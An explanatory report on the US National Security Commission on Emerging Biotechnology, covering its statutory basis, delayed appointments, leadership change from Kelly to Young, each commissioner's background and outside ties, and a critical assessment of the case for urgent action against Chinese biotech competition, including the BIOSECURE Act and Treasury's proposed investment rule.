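# The commissioners of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

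## How the commission was created and how its leadership changed

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary body that advises the US Congress on emerging biotechnology, meaning new methods of engineering living things or their parts for medicine, farming, industry or defense. Congress created it in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022, the annual law that sets US defense policy. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, has chaired the commission since September 2024. Michelle Rozo, a molecular biologist and former National Security Council official, is vice chair. The eleven commissioners are four members of Congress and seven outside experts. They published their main report, with 49 recommendations, in April 2025. The commission's legal authority ends on December 31, 2026.

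The idea for the commission grew out of an effort by two military veterans in the House, Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Seth Moulton, according to With Honor Action (2022), an advocacy group that works with veterans in Congress. The group compared the commission to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, two earlier bipartisan commissions on emerging security problems.

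### What the commission can and cannot do

A congressional advisory commission studies a problem and recommends action to Congress and the executive branch, but it cannot make law. Section 1091 of the 2022 act, reprinted as the U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, placed the commission in the legislative branch and required it to examine emerging biotechnology as it pertains to the missions of the Department of Defense. The subjects it had to consider included US competitiveness, foreign investment, education, international standards, data sharing, the risks of military use, and related ethical and environmental questions. The commissioners could also take up any other subject they thought relevant to national security.

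The commission can ask any federal agency for information, and the head of the agency must supply it when the commission's chair makes the request. Agencies may lend the commission staff, and it can hire consultants and accept gifts of goods and services, but not money. Section 1091 does not authorize it to issue regulations, award research grants or force a private company to testify.

Congress is also free to ignore the advice. The Congressional Research Service, in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), told lawmakers only that they might consider the recommendations and examine whether any warranted action. The commission's influence therefore depends on legislators who take up its ideas. Four commissioners are members of Congress and can introduce bills themselves, but other members do so too. In August 2026, two representatives who are not commissioners, Ohio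 Republican Bob Latta and Michigan Democrat Debbie Dingell, introduced a bill on biomanufacturing (making products with living cells or their components) that aligned with two of the recommendations.

In its September newsletter, the NSCEB (2026) counted 26 provisions signed into law that reflect 25 of its recommendations. The count includes provisions that only partly adopt a recommendation.

### Twelve seats and eight appointing offices

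Section 1091 provided for twelve commissioners and divided the appointments among eight congressional leaders. Four of these leaders were the chairs and ranking members of the Senate and House armed services committees, which oversee the military. A chair comes from the party that controls the chamber, and a ranking member is the senior committee member from the minority party. Each of the four had two seats to fill, one with a member of their own chamber and one with somebody from outside it. The other four, the party leaders of the House and Senate, had one seat each and could choose a legislator or an outsider.

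| Appointing office | Holder in 2022 | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, Senate Armed Services Committee | Jack Reed (Democrat) | One senator, one outsider |
| Ranking member, Senate Armed Services Committee | Jim Inhofe (Republican) | One senator, one outsider |
| Chair, House Armed Services Committee | Adam Smith (Democrat) | One representative, one outsider |
| Ranking member, House Armed Services Committee | Mike Rogers (Republican) | One representative, one outsider |
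| Speaker of the House | Nancy Pelosi (Democrat) | One |
| House minority leader | Kevin McCarthy (Republican) | One |
| Senate majority leader | Chuck Schumer (Democrat) | One |
| Senate minority leader | Mitch McConnell (Republican) | One |

Every majority office in the table has a minority counterpart with the same number of seats, so each party's leaders made six appointments. The split would have been the same whichever party controlled either chamber.

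Commissioners from outside Congress had to come from private civilian life and be recognized experts with relevant professional experience. That experience could be in emerging biotechnology, in its use by policymakers and military leaders, or in the implementation, funding or oversight of national security policy. A former budget official or congressional aide could therefore qualify without training in biology. The outside members count as federal employees, and all commissioners must follow congressional ethics rules.

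Commissioners serve for the life of the commission. When one leaves, the replacement must be appointed in the same way as the original member, and the vacancy does not reduce the commission's powers. The current holder of the office that appointed a commissioner can remove that commissioner, but only for cause, after giving notice of the cause, and with the agreement of three quarters of the serving members. That requires nine votes whether the commission has eleven or twelve members.

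The chairs of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees jointly pick the commission's chair from among its members, and the committees' ranking members jointly pick the vice chair. A party that controls both chambers therefore chooses the chair alone, while a Democrat and a Republican have to agree on the choice when control is split.

### Appointments after the deadline

The act became law on December 27, 2021, and the commission came into existence 30 days later, on January 26, 2022. Appointments were due within another 45 days, by March 12.

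The four committee leaders announced their eight choices on March 17. The Office of Senator Todd Young, in *Young Named to National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2022), said that Inhofe had appointed Young and listed the other seven: Senator Alex Padilla, Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna, Dov Zakheim, Paul Arcangeli, Alexander Titus and Jason Kelly. The announcement came five days after the deadline, but the leaders may have made the appointments on time and publicized them later.

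The four seats that the party leaders had to fill stayed open much longer. Inside Defense, a trade publication that covers the Pentagon, reported in March that the leaders had not yet made their choices. On June 2, nearly twelve weeks past the deadline, Rye Barcott of With Honor Action wrote to Pelosi, McCarthy, Schumer and McConnell and urged them to fill the seats. On December 30, Inside Defense listed the last four commissioners: Rozo, Eric Schmidt, Angela Belcher and Dawn Meyerriecks. Late announcements probably do not explain the delay, because Barcott was still asking for the appointments in June.

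Under the law, if a leader missed the deadline, the authority to make that appointment expired and the commission shrank by one seat. Read literally, the clause would have cut the commission to eight members after four late appointments, and excluded the person who became its vice chair. But the committee leaders announced all twelve people as the full roster under section 1091. A defective appointment would have had limited effects outside the commission, because it only gave advice and issued no rules or grants that could be overturned.

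The delay upset the commission's schedule. The original law required an interim report by January 26, 2023, one year after the commission's establishment and 27 days after the announcement of the full roster. The commissioners delivered it in December 2023.

### From Kelly to Young

The December 2022 announcement, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections*, also named Kelly as chair and Rozo as vice chair. Kelly was co-founder and chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells for customers in the chemical, pharmaceutical, food and energy industries.

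All four committee leaders made the announcement together, but the law divided the choice between them. Democrats then controlled both chambers, so two Democrats, Reed and Smith, were entitled to choose Kelly. Two Republicans, Inhofe and Rogers, were entitled to choose Rozo, although Rozo had most recently worked on the National Security Council of a Democratic president. On leaving, Kelly thanked Rogers for the opportunity to serve, which suggests that Rogers had appointed Kelly to the commission before the two Democrats made Kelly chair.

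Kelly's chairmanship ended on September 12, 2024, when the NSCEB published *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024). Under section 1091, the two committee chairs jointly chose his successor. Republicans had taken the House by then, so the chairs were Reed, a Democrat, and Rogers, a Republican. They chose Young, a Republican senator who had been a commissioner since 2022. Rozo remained vice chair. The commission planned to publish its main report in early 2025, and it now had a chair who could introduce and vote on the legislation that the report would call for.

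Kelly said the reason for leaving was to focus fully on Ginkgo again. Reed and Rogers thanked Kelly and called companies like Ginkgo integral to the government's work on biotechnology and national security. None of the three cited a conflict between the chairmanship and Ginkgo's business as a reason for the departure, and their statements don't support inferring one.

Kelly left the commission altogether, and nobody filled the seat. The NSCEB's *About the Commissioners* lists eleven people, all of the December 2022 commissioners except Kelly. In April 2025, the Congressional Research Service still described a commission of twelve, which was the number of seats in the original law but one more than the number of people serving. Section 1091 sets a deadline for the original appointments but not for filling later vacancies, so the seat could lawfully stay empty.

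If Rogers made the original appointment, he would have done so in 2022 as the House committee's ranking member. The right to name a successor belonged to that office, which Smith held by September 2024.

### Khanna's bill and the closing date

On October 1, 2024, less than three weeks after Young's selection, Khanna introduced H.R. 9900, the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024). The bill, which went to the House Armed Services Committee, would have changed section 1091 in three places:

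- Late appointments would "nevertheless be considered valid". These words would have replaced the clause under which the authority to appoint expired and the commission shrank.
- The commission would have had another six months to deliver its final report.
- The commission would have closed on December 31, 2026, instead of 18 months after submitting that report.

Khanna's bill would have struck out the clause on late appointments, so the clause was still in force in October 2024. The deadline for the final report had already been extended. The original act allowed two years from the commission's establishment, but the text that the bill amended allowed three. Those three years ended on January 26, 2025, and the bill's extra six months would have moved the deadline to July 26. The commission issued the report on April 8.

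Under the original closing rule, the commission would have ended on October 8, 2026, 18 months after April 8, 2025. But the commission says its statutory authority expires on December 31, 2026, the date Khanna proposed. H.R. 9900 as introduced had no legal force, so the commission's date implies that Congress changed the rule in an enacted law. The commission does not name that law in its September 2026 newsletter or on its page about the commissioners.

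This also leaves some doubt about whether Congress validated the late appointments. It did if it enacted Khanna's text as a whole, which the matching date makes plausible, but it could have adopted the new closing date without the clause on appointments.

Before the bill, the commission had already planned to work until the end of 2026, as it stated in a July update (NSCEB, 2024). By September 2026 its staff were preparing to close. They joked that the commission had four months left before it would "disappear into the sunset", and they mentioned no extension. Congress would need to pass another law for the commission to keep its authority after December 31.

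### The executive director and the staff

Caitlin Frazer runs the commission's daily work as executive director. The commissioners appoint the executive director under section 1091, and the director hires the other staff with their approval. The Defense Department and other agencies can lend the commission employees for free, and the law provides for faster security clearances so staff can work with classified material.

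Since the April 2025 report, staff have spent much of their time trying to get its recommendations adopted. They track bills, collect endorsements from outside organizations and run a series of regional visits called the Biotech Across America Roadshow, which had reached 27 states by August 2026. That month, staff toured facilities in Kansas and took a bipartisan group of congressional aides to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Commissioners joined the stops in Rhode Island and Washington State. The commission has also continued to publish research, including a September 2026 analysis of brain-computer interfaces.

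Frazer also speaks for the commission in public. In 2026, the ChinaPower podcast of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, made two episodes on biotechnology. Young discussed why the field had become an area of competition with China in the first, and Frazer discussed the recommendations in detail in the second. In the September newsletter, Frazer asked each reader and their organization to think of one new action they would take in 2027, after the commission closes.

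## The eleven commissioners and what each brought

Four of the eleven commissioners are members of Congress, two from each chamber and two from each party. The NSCEB describes the other seven as industry leaders, academics and former defense and intelligence officials.

### The four members of Congress

Before becoming a commissioner, Senator Todd Young of Indiana was the lead Republican co-sponsor of the Endless Frontier Act. According to his office, the bill would invest in fields like biotechnology and set up technology hubs away from the coasts. When he joined the commission in March 2022, he said that both the promise and the dangers of biotechnology needed scrutiny. In the Congress that opened in January 2025, he sat on the Senate's Commerce, Finance and Intelligence committees. Indiana has a large farm economy and is home to the drugmaker Eli Lilly.

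Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, has worked with Young on farm legislation. Jack Reed appointed him to one of the two seats for senators, as Jim Inhofe had given the other to Young. In 2025 Padilla sat on the Judiciary and the Environment and Public Works committees. After Dianne Feinstein died in 2023, he took her place on the National Security Working Group, a smaller bipartisan panel, according to his office in *Padilla Appointed to Senate National Security Working Group*.

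In 2024, Young and Senator Alex Padilla introduced three bills based on the commission's work, as Young said in Bio.News' *Exclusive interview with Sen. Todd Young*. The next year they reintroduced two of them in a package of six, which Padilla's office described in *Padilla, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislative Package to Advance American Biotech*. The three bills Padilla led would create an assistant secretary of agriculture for national security, an office of biotechnology policy in the Department of Agriculture, and an independent foundation to help companies bring biotechnology products to market. Young's three would set up a national center for synthetic biology, fund research on the safety of engineered organisms, and renew a program that promotes products made from biological materials. The two senators wanted to attach the package to the Farm Bill, the large law on agriculture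 and food that Congress passes periodically.

Senator Alex Padilla's public case for biotechnology is mostly about jobs. When the commission published its main report on April 8, 2025, he said the field would create well-paid work at all skill levels in farming, health care, defense and manufacturing. His office published the remarks, with statements from several other commissioners, in *Padilla, Bipartisan National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Urge Swift Action*. California already has a great deal of this work, and the commission published accounts of the state's industry in December 2025 and of San Diego's in June 2026.

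Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, put more weight on rivalry with China. In the same April 2025 release, she said the United States had to take the lead in biotechnology and move ahead of China in this century. The next day, the commission's members of Congress introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would create a White House office to coordinate federal work on biotechnology. Bice sits on the House Appropriations Committee, which writes the annual spending bills, so she also has a say over funding. Her district includes part of Oklahoma City, where the commission visited a biotechnology and biomanufacturing center in August 2025, according to NSCEB's *Latest Work*, a dated list of its releases.

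Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, represents a district in Silicon Valley. NDTV's *Indian American Ro Khanna named to Biden's top body on emerging biotech* reported that Adam Smith selected him, which leaves Mike Rogers as the leader who appointed Bice. At the time, Khanna sat on the House Armed Services, Agriculture, and Oversight and Reform committees and was deputy whip of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing House Democrats. In an April 2025 statement, he nonetheless called for lighter rules, saying that outdated regulations were stifling American ingenuity in biotechnology and that only Congress could fix this.

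Khanna has also worked on the supply of trained people. The NSCEB promoted three workforce bills in September 2026, and he is a sponsor of the first two:

- The Federal Biotechnology Workforce Assessment Act (H.R. 8930) would direct the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to define the biotechnology workforce together with other agencies. They would then assess how many such workers the government has and will need. Khanna's co-sponsors are two Republicans, Richard McCormick and Pete Sessions.
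- The Biotechnology Workforce Alignment Act (H.R. 8938) would direct the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, to support training routes into biotechnology and match them to federal research spending. McCormick and Khanna head a list of six sponsors.
- The Biotechnology for All High School Students Act (H.R. 8268) would let the same foundation award competitive grants for teacher training, classroom resources and partnerships. Its seven sponsors include Seth Moulton, who had pushed for the commission's creation.

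H.R. 8930 is the most modest of the three because it would not pay for training. But agencies cannot say how many biotechnology workers they lack until they agree on which jobs count as biotechnology jobs.

All these bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress opens in January 2027. The commission will have closed by then, so any of the four who want to continue its work will do so as ordinary legislators. Young and Padilla won six-year terms in 2022 and keep their seats until January 2029. Bice won re-election on November 3, according to OU Daily's *Incumbent Stephanie Bice wins US House seat, defeats Jena Nelson* (2026). Khanna's place in the new House depended on that day's vote in California's 17th District.

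The election also changed how much each of them can do. Democrats won both chambers, so Young and Bice will be in the minority. Blach (2026) reported in *Oklahoma's influence in Capitol Hill under threat* that Oklahoma's Republicans held all their seats but that the change of control threatened the state's influence. The majority party decides which bills reach a vote, so a Democratic sponsor such as Padilla will be more useful for the commission's unfinished proposals in 2027 than in 2026. The bills' bipartisan sponsorship should soften the effect.

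### The seven outside experts

Michelle Rozo, the vice chair, has worked in the laboratory and in government. She holds a doctorate from Johns Hopkins University and studied severe infectious diseases as a staff scientist with the Naval Medical Research Center at Fort Detrick, Maryland, according to NSCEB's *Dr. Michelle Rozo*. She later became the Pentagon's principal director for biotechnology, overseeing research and development across the department. In 2021 and 2022 she was director of technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee credited her with coordinating development of the National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative while she was at the council.

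She is now also vice president of technical capabilities at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology useful to US national security. As vice chair, she often speaks for the commission. In August 2026, it published testimony she had prepared for the Senate Finance Committee's health care subcommittee. In April 2025, she said that technology was neither good nor bad in itself and that what mattered was who used it.

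Angela Belcher is the commission's leading research scientist. She heads the Department of Biological Engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and holds posts in materials science and at MIT's cancer institute, according to *Angela Belcher*, a profile by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the industry's trade association. Her doctorate is in inorganic chemistry, the study of substances such as metals and minerals.

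Belcher's research uses biology to make materials that factories usually make with heat and harsh chemicals. An abalone builds its hard shell from minerals in seawater, using proteins to control how the crystals grow. Her laboratory does something similar with a virus that infects only bacteria. The researchers make a huge number of variants, each with slightly different surface proteins, and expose them to a chosen metal or semiconductor. They wash away the viruses that don't stick, multiply those that do, and repeat. The remaining viruses can then act as tiny scaffolds on which the material collects. The laboratory has made battery electrodes this way.

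Belcher has also used biology to make display screens and find cancers early, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Commissioner Receives National Medal of Science* (2025). She received the medal, the country's highest honor for scientists and engineers, on January 3, 2025. According to the same announcement, she had long collaborated with the Defense Department, and her experience had informed proposals to help turn laboratory ideas into large-scale commercial products. On June 18, 2025, she and Rozo presented the commission's report in Boston at the annual convention of the trade association, whose chief executive, John Crowley, interviewed them, as Bio.News reported in *NSCEB members tell BIO 2025 about biotech and national security* (2025).

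Alexander Titus was assistant director for biotechnology in the Pentagon office that oversees defense research, Inside Defense reported in 2022. By the time he was appointed to the commission, he was a product strategy and operations lead at Google Research, where his job was to align research priorities with the company's product priorities. In August 2026, he and fellow commissioner Paul Arcangeli represented the commission on a stop in Seattle that included the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research center, and Arzeda, a bioindustrial company.

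Dawn Meyerriecks spent much of her career buying and building technology for intelligence agencies. From 2009 to 2013 she was the assistant director of national intelligence for acquisition, technology and facilities, according to *Dawn Meyerriecks*, a profile by the geospatial intelligence association USGIF. She then moved to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and rose to deputy director for science and technology. USGIF dates that appointment to October 2015, while George Mason University's *Dawn Meyerriecks* lists her as head of the science directorate from 2014 to 2021. She had earlier been an executive at the internet company AOL. Neither profile mentions training or research in biology, and her experience is more relevant to how a government agency adopts and uses new technology.

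Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had chaired a very similar commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created it in the annual defense act for 2019, and it delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed later that year. None of its fifteen members was a sitting legislator, so, unlike the biotechnology commission, it had to find outside sponsors for all its proposals. Schmidt had also been the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology.

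Arcangeli and Dov Zakheim know how Congress and the Pentagon make decisions about defense. Arcangeli worked for the House Armed Services Committee for 18 years. He was its staff director when the leaders announced his appointment in March 2022, and he retired that spring. The committee writes the House version of the annual defense act, and many of the commission's recommendations have become law through that act. Zakheim was the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief financial officer, from 2001 to 2004. In 2022 he was a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and a senior fellow at CNA, a nonprofit research organization that works on defense. A comptroller learns which programs gain or lose money in the annual budget, which the commission needed to know to propose new defense spending.

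### Outside work and the ethics rules

Several of the experts have worked in fields on which the commission advises Congress. Rozo's biography lists her employer as In-Q-Tel, which invests in new technology for national security. The commission sponsored a study at the National Academies, which advise the government on science. In a biographical note on one participant, a molecular biologist named Dymond, the National Academies disclosed that she and a commissioner both worked for In-Q-Tel, in different units. The note did not name the commissioner, but Rozo fits the description. The National Academies did not accuse either person of a conflict of interest.

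Meyerriecks has the longest published list of outside positions. George Mason University lists her on the boards of Google Public Sector, QTS Data Centers, the quantum technology company Infleqtion and Siemens Government Technologies, among others. It also describes her as a senior adviser to the investment firm Blackstone and a consultant to the CIA and the National Security Agency. The companies on the list work mainly in computing, space and defense, not biotechnology, but computing is relevant to the commission, which also advises on artificial intelligence in biology.

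Three of the seven experts have had a role at Google or one of its divisions: Schmidt as chief executive, Titus as an employee and Meyerriecks as a board member. They held these roles at different times, and the roles do not show that Google influenced any recommendation.

Section 1091 allows this kind of outside work. Congress sought experts from private life, who often have jobs or investments in their field. The section requires the commission to document any gift it accepts and to avoid conflicts of interest and the appearance of them. The rule on conflicts is in the subsection on gifts, so it is not clear whether it also covers a commissioner's own job or investments. For those, the section relies on the ethics rules that the House and Senate apply to their employees. It sets no rule for when a commissioner must withdraw from a discussion and does not require the commission to publish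 its members' financial interests.

The experts' biographies describe their jobs, but section 1091 does not guarantee that readers can also learn about their investments. The risk of conflicts of interest is smaller than it would be at a regulator, because the commission only gives advice. But that advice covers where public money should go, and a list of members' holdings would help legislators judge it.

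### Expertise the commission has and lacks

The commission is strongest in defense experience. All seven experts have worked for, advised or overseen the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, including Belcher, whose career has otherwise been in universities. The group can also follow a new material from laboratory research to Pentagon funding. Jason Kelly, who left in 2024, was the only member running a biotechnology company when appointed, although the NSCEB describes Belcher as a business leader as well as a scientist.

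The commissioners have much less experience in public health. None of the careers above includes a senior post at a health agency or a hospital. Rozo's work on severe infectious diseases is the closest to public health experience, and it is also the clearest example of laboratory experience in biosecurity, the protection of people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms. No commissioner has made a career in bioethics, although section 1091 required the commission to consider ethical, legal and social questions. None of the experts came from the agencies that decide whether a new drug, crop or engineered microbe may be sold.

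Much of this follows from the law, which tied the commission to the Defense Department's missions and did not name health, ethics or regulation among the fields that qualified an expert. That was a reasonable choice for a study of military uses, but the commission has gone well beyond them. In 2026 alone it published a strategy for rare diseases and proposals to change how the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical products, and its legislators have written bills on farming and food.

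The commission can fill some of these gaps with staff, consultants and studies like the one at the National Academies. Outside advisers can correct technical mistakes, but they do not vote on the recommendations. A former drug regulator on the commission might have asked the other members which safety checks they would give up for faster approval, and a bioethicist might have pressed them on the limits of military research.

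## The case Young and Rozo make for urgent action against Chinese competition

Todd Young and Michelle Rozo argue that the United States is close to losing its lead in biotechnology. They say the country's security and economy depend on the technology because it matters to defense, supply chains and economic growth. They also argue that China has treated biotechnology as a national priority for about 20 years, and that if the United States loses its lead, it may never regain it. In their view, Congress had about three years from April 2025 to prevent that loss.

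Rozo made the case on the commission's behalf on August 4, 2026, before the Senate Finance Committee's health care subcommittee. Young, who also chairs that subcommittee, opened the hearing as a senator.

### The four premises and their evidence

On his U.S. Congress web page, Young describes biotechnology as the next phase of a competition with China that will define the century. He has stressed different parts of the field for different audiences. In *There's a real urgency to be ready when that bioconvergence happens* (2025), an interview in Issues in Science and Technology, he discussed farming, industry and warfare. At the August 2026 hearing, he spoke mostly about health and jobs. In his opening statement, included in his *Young Chairs Hearing on American Biotechnology Leadership* (2026), he said that if China took the lead, skilled jobs could move abroad, new treatments could stop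 reaching Americans first, and China could use drug supplies as a weapon.

The economic part of this premise is the easiest to support. Young said that the life sciences employ around 70,000 people in Indiana alone. The military part depends more on guesses about the future. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quoted a passage of the April 2025 report in which the commissioners imagined genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers with "fused human and artificial intelligence". In Congress, the commission promotes much more ordinary military uses, such as blood products that keep without refrigeration.

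On the second premise, Young told CBN News (*Alarm Sounded*) that China had invested in biotechnology for two decades and focused on problems that would help its fighters. In *Prepared testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo* (2026), Rozo also spoke of a 20-year national strategy, which she said China had pursued by legal and illegal means. Her main evidence that the strategy had worked was the number of foreign drug companies that now license Chinese discoveries, paying for the right to develop and sell them. In 2025, companies signed more than 150 such deals with Chinese firms, worth over $135 billion. That was nearly triple the 2024 total, and she said 2026 was on pace to exceed 2025.

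In June 2026 the commission added an analysis of what the Chinese government had done since the April 2025 report. It found that China had acted in five areas the report also covered: national strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data. In its July newsletter, the commission described this as China "running the NSCEB's playbook". The overlap is weak evidence of copying, because almost any government that wanted to build up an industry would act in those five areas, and the commissioners themselves say China started 20 years ago.

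The third premise, that the loss would be permanent, gives the argument its urgency. The commission warned in its April 2025 report that if China got there first, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up". Rozo told senators that the leading country would gain lasting advantages, and compared biotechnology to telecommunications, electric vehicles, batteries and critical minerals. Her examples show that dependence on a rival's industry is costly and slow to undo. But China's own rise suggests that a country that falls behind can catch up. John Crowley, head of the industry's trade association, told senators that Chinese companies' share of the world's innovative drugs in development rose from 4% to 32% in a decade.

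Young's argument applies even if a permanent loss is unlikely. "Our job in government is to deal with tail risks," he told *The Washingtonian*, in a remark the NSCEB reprinted. A tail risk is an improbable event with very bad consequences. On that view, even a modest chance of permanent dependence could justify spending now, if the spending reduced that chance and did little harm itself.

The fourth premise is the deadline. In a joint message in NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (February 2026), Young and Rozo repeated that policymakers had been given three years from April 2025, and added that China was moving faster than they had expected. They did not explain how the commission had arrived at three years or tie April 2028 to a particular event, so the deadline works better as a call for haste than as a forecast.

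### What has changed since the report

The commissioners' assessments of who is ahead have become more pessimistic. In October 2025, Young and Crowley (2025) wrote in *Republican Senator*, a *Newsweek* column, that America still led the world but that China was catching up fast. Four months later, Young and Rozo wrote that the United States was losing the race. By August, Rozo's first message to the subcommittee was that China had begun to surpass the United States in key domains, particularly in developing new drugs.

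Young, by contrast, spoke at the same hearing of ensuring that the United States "remains" the global leader. The two positions are compatible if the country leads overall but trails in some fields. In an August episode of ChinaPower, the podcast of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), he discussed American strengths as well as vulnerabilities, according to CSIS's *Part I*. His September interview with the trade publication Fierce Biotech covered the growth of China's drug industry and one remedy, a biotechnology leader in the White House.

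### The main proposals

According to the Congressional Research Service, the commissioners recommended that the United States invest at least $15 billion in emerging biotechnology over five years. The money was also meant to attract private investment.

They also wanted one White House office to coordinate the many agencies that fund, regulate or buy biotechnology. The National Biotechnology Initiative Act would give the president 180 days to set up a government-wide initiative led by a new National Biotechnology Coordination Office, according to NSCEB's *The National Biotechnology Initiative Act (NBIA)* (2025). BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, puts the bill's cost at about $132 million over five years. That is less than 1% of the $15 billion, because the bill would pay for coordination and leave most of the investment to other laws.

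Congress has not created the office. The Senate's health committee held a hearing on March 19, 2026, the last action that BillTrack50 had recorded by May. In June, Stephanie Bice drafted an amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), that would instead have added the initiative and its office to an existing research law. In September, Young was still asking for a White House leader who "has the president's ear", Maddox (2026) reported in *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*.

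Timmerman Report's *Biotech Needs Its Own David Sacks* (2026) made a similar case by comparing biotechnology with artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency. President Trump gave responsibility for both of those fields to David Sacks, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, and executive orders with deadlines followed within weeks. Sacks's influence came from the president's trust, which a law cannot provide. The president could ignore the director of a biotechnology office created by Congress, though the office would at least outlast one administration.

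The third proposal was simpler regulation. In July 2025 the commission asked companies and researchers to suggest specific changes that would give biotechnology products faster, science-based routes to market, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The fourth proposal, on which Congress has made the most progress, was to limit dealings with certain Chinese companies.

### The BIOSECURE Act and the investment rule

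The BIOSECURE Act restricts the use of Chinese biotechnology companies in work for the US government. According to its record of releases, the commission sent Congress a letter supporting the bill in May 2024 and welcomed the House's vote for it that September. Jason Kelly was still chair both times, so the commission supported the bill before Young became chair.

A version of the BIOSECURE Act became law on December 18, 2025, when Trump signed the annual defense act for 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explained in *U.S. updates outbound investment rule, adopts BIOSECURE Act* (2025) that the BIOSECURE Act prohibits federal contractors from using certain Chinese biotechnology equipment. It works through government purchasing and does not ban private trade with China.

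The government also has to name "biotechnology companies of concern", but it had not published the list by late October 2026. Until it does, contractors cannot know everything the law covers. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies with Chinese military ties, the 1260H list, which it updated in June. Young applauded the inclusion of biotechnology firms and said the United States also had to invest in alternatives to them.

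A second restriction, which the Treasury Department proposed on October 22, 2026, may go further. It would prohibit Americans from investing in Chinese companies across much of biotechnology. The proposal covers companies that use biological systems to make medicines, biofuels or new materials, and those that make biomanufacturing equipment or brain-computer interfaces, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Treasury added biotechnology, which the law behind the rule did not expressly name. Public comments are due on December 7, and Treasury must issue a final rule by March 13, 2027.

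### Would the limits harm patients and research?

Wu (2026), in *At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms*, reported in June that investors, executives and analysts in the American industry objected to blanket bans on deals with Chinese companies, fearing they would hold back American entrepreneurs. Such deals may let a small company build its business around a drug discovered in China, and American patients may get a treatment sooner because a US company licensed it.

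Neither the BIOSECURE Act nor the Treasury proposal is a blanket ban, but the proposal is much broader than the research firm Rhodium Group anticipated in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. Its analysts thought Treasury would begin by asking investors to report biotechnology deals, and would prohibit at most a few with clear military uses. They also warned that American drug companies could lose access to Chinese discoveries while European competitors kept theirs.

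Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. Curbs on China Investments Put Biotech Innovation at Risk* (2026) raised a similar objection. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese government and has an obvious interest in the outcome, but American investors had voiced much the same worry four months earlier.

*Chinese Drug Licensing Boom Seen Intact*, from the Chinese financial news service Yicai Global, reports that industry insiders expected ordinary licensing to continue largely as before under the rule. They expected trouble for deals in which Americans buy shares or set up a new company to develop a Chinese drug. If they are right, patients will lose less than critics fear, but the rule will do little about the licensing boom that Rozo presented as a sign of China's rise.

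Rozo said that people often asked her whether a Chinese cancer breakthrough wouldn't be a good thing for patients. She called the question fair, but said it matters who controls a medicine and whether Americans can rely on the supplier in a crisis. She said China had already restricted exports of critical minerals, and asked why it would keep supplying lifesaving drugs during a conflict. She asked senators to imagine doctors forced to ration treatment.

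The mineral restrictions are good evidence that China is willing to use its exports as leverage, but whether it could do the same with a given medicine depends on where the drug is made and whether another factory could replace the supply. Rozo did not name a drug for which the United States has no alternative. Licensing a Chinese drug also doesn't necessarily mean depending on Chinese factories, because the US company that buys the rights may be able to make it at home. Her argument is strongest for ingredients and manufacturing, where a cutoff could leave pharmacies without medicines, and weaker for discoveries that American companies have already licensed. Restricting those discoveries would harm patients immediately, and the benefit is less certain.

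### How well do the figures measure a Chinese lead?

Licensing totals show that foreign companies value Chinese research, but overstate how much those companies have paid. The announced value of a drug license usually includes later payments that the buyer owes only if the drug succeeds in trials or reaches sales targets, and many drugs fail before then.

Crowley gave senators two other measures. China accounted for 30% of the world's new clinical trials as of March 2025, against 35% for the United States. In 2024 it had the 32% share of drugs in development mentioned above, according to the industry database Pharmaprojects. Both figures make China a close competitor. Neither accounts for quality, so a slightly altered version of an existing medicine can count as much as a new kind of treatment. Crowley's association also represents companies that would benefit from many of the commission's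 proposals.

Respondents to a survey by the Cure Innovation Index saw the United States as the overall leader and China as the clear leader in two of six areas, clinical development and supply chains, according to a Reuters report that the commission reprinted in July. The survey measures opinion, but its results are consistent with the trial figures.

Alan Palkowitz, who heads the Indiana Biosciences Research Institute, testified at the same hearing as Rozo. In *From Discovery to Delivery*, Palkowitz (2026) told senators that America remained the world's leader in biomedical discovery, but that too few discoveries became medicines, companies and domestic manufacturing. His testimony is hard to reconcile with an unqualified statement that the United States is losing, but fits more easily with Rozo's narrower claim about "key domains". The evidence supports her claim better than the February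 message.

### Is public money the right remedy?

If Palkowitz is right that American laboratories already lead, the $15 billion would do more good in testing and manufacturing than in early research. In *Public Funding of R&D and Fair Drug Prices Are Essential*, Kesselheim (2025), a Harvard medical professor, told the Senate health committee that biotechnology needed both public research funding and fair prices. His position supports public investment, but it also requires that taxpayers be able to afford the medicines they helped to fund, a concern that rivalry with China can overshadow.

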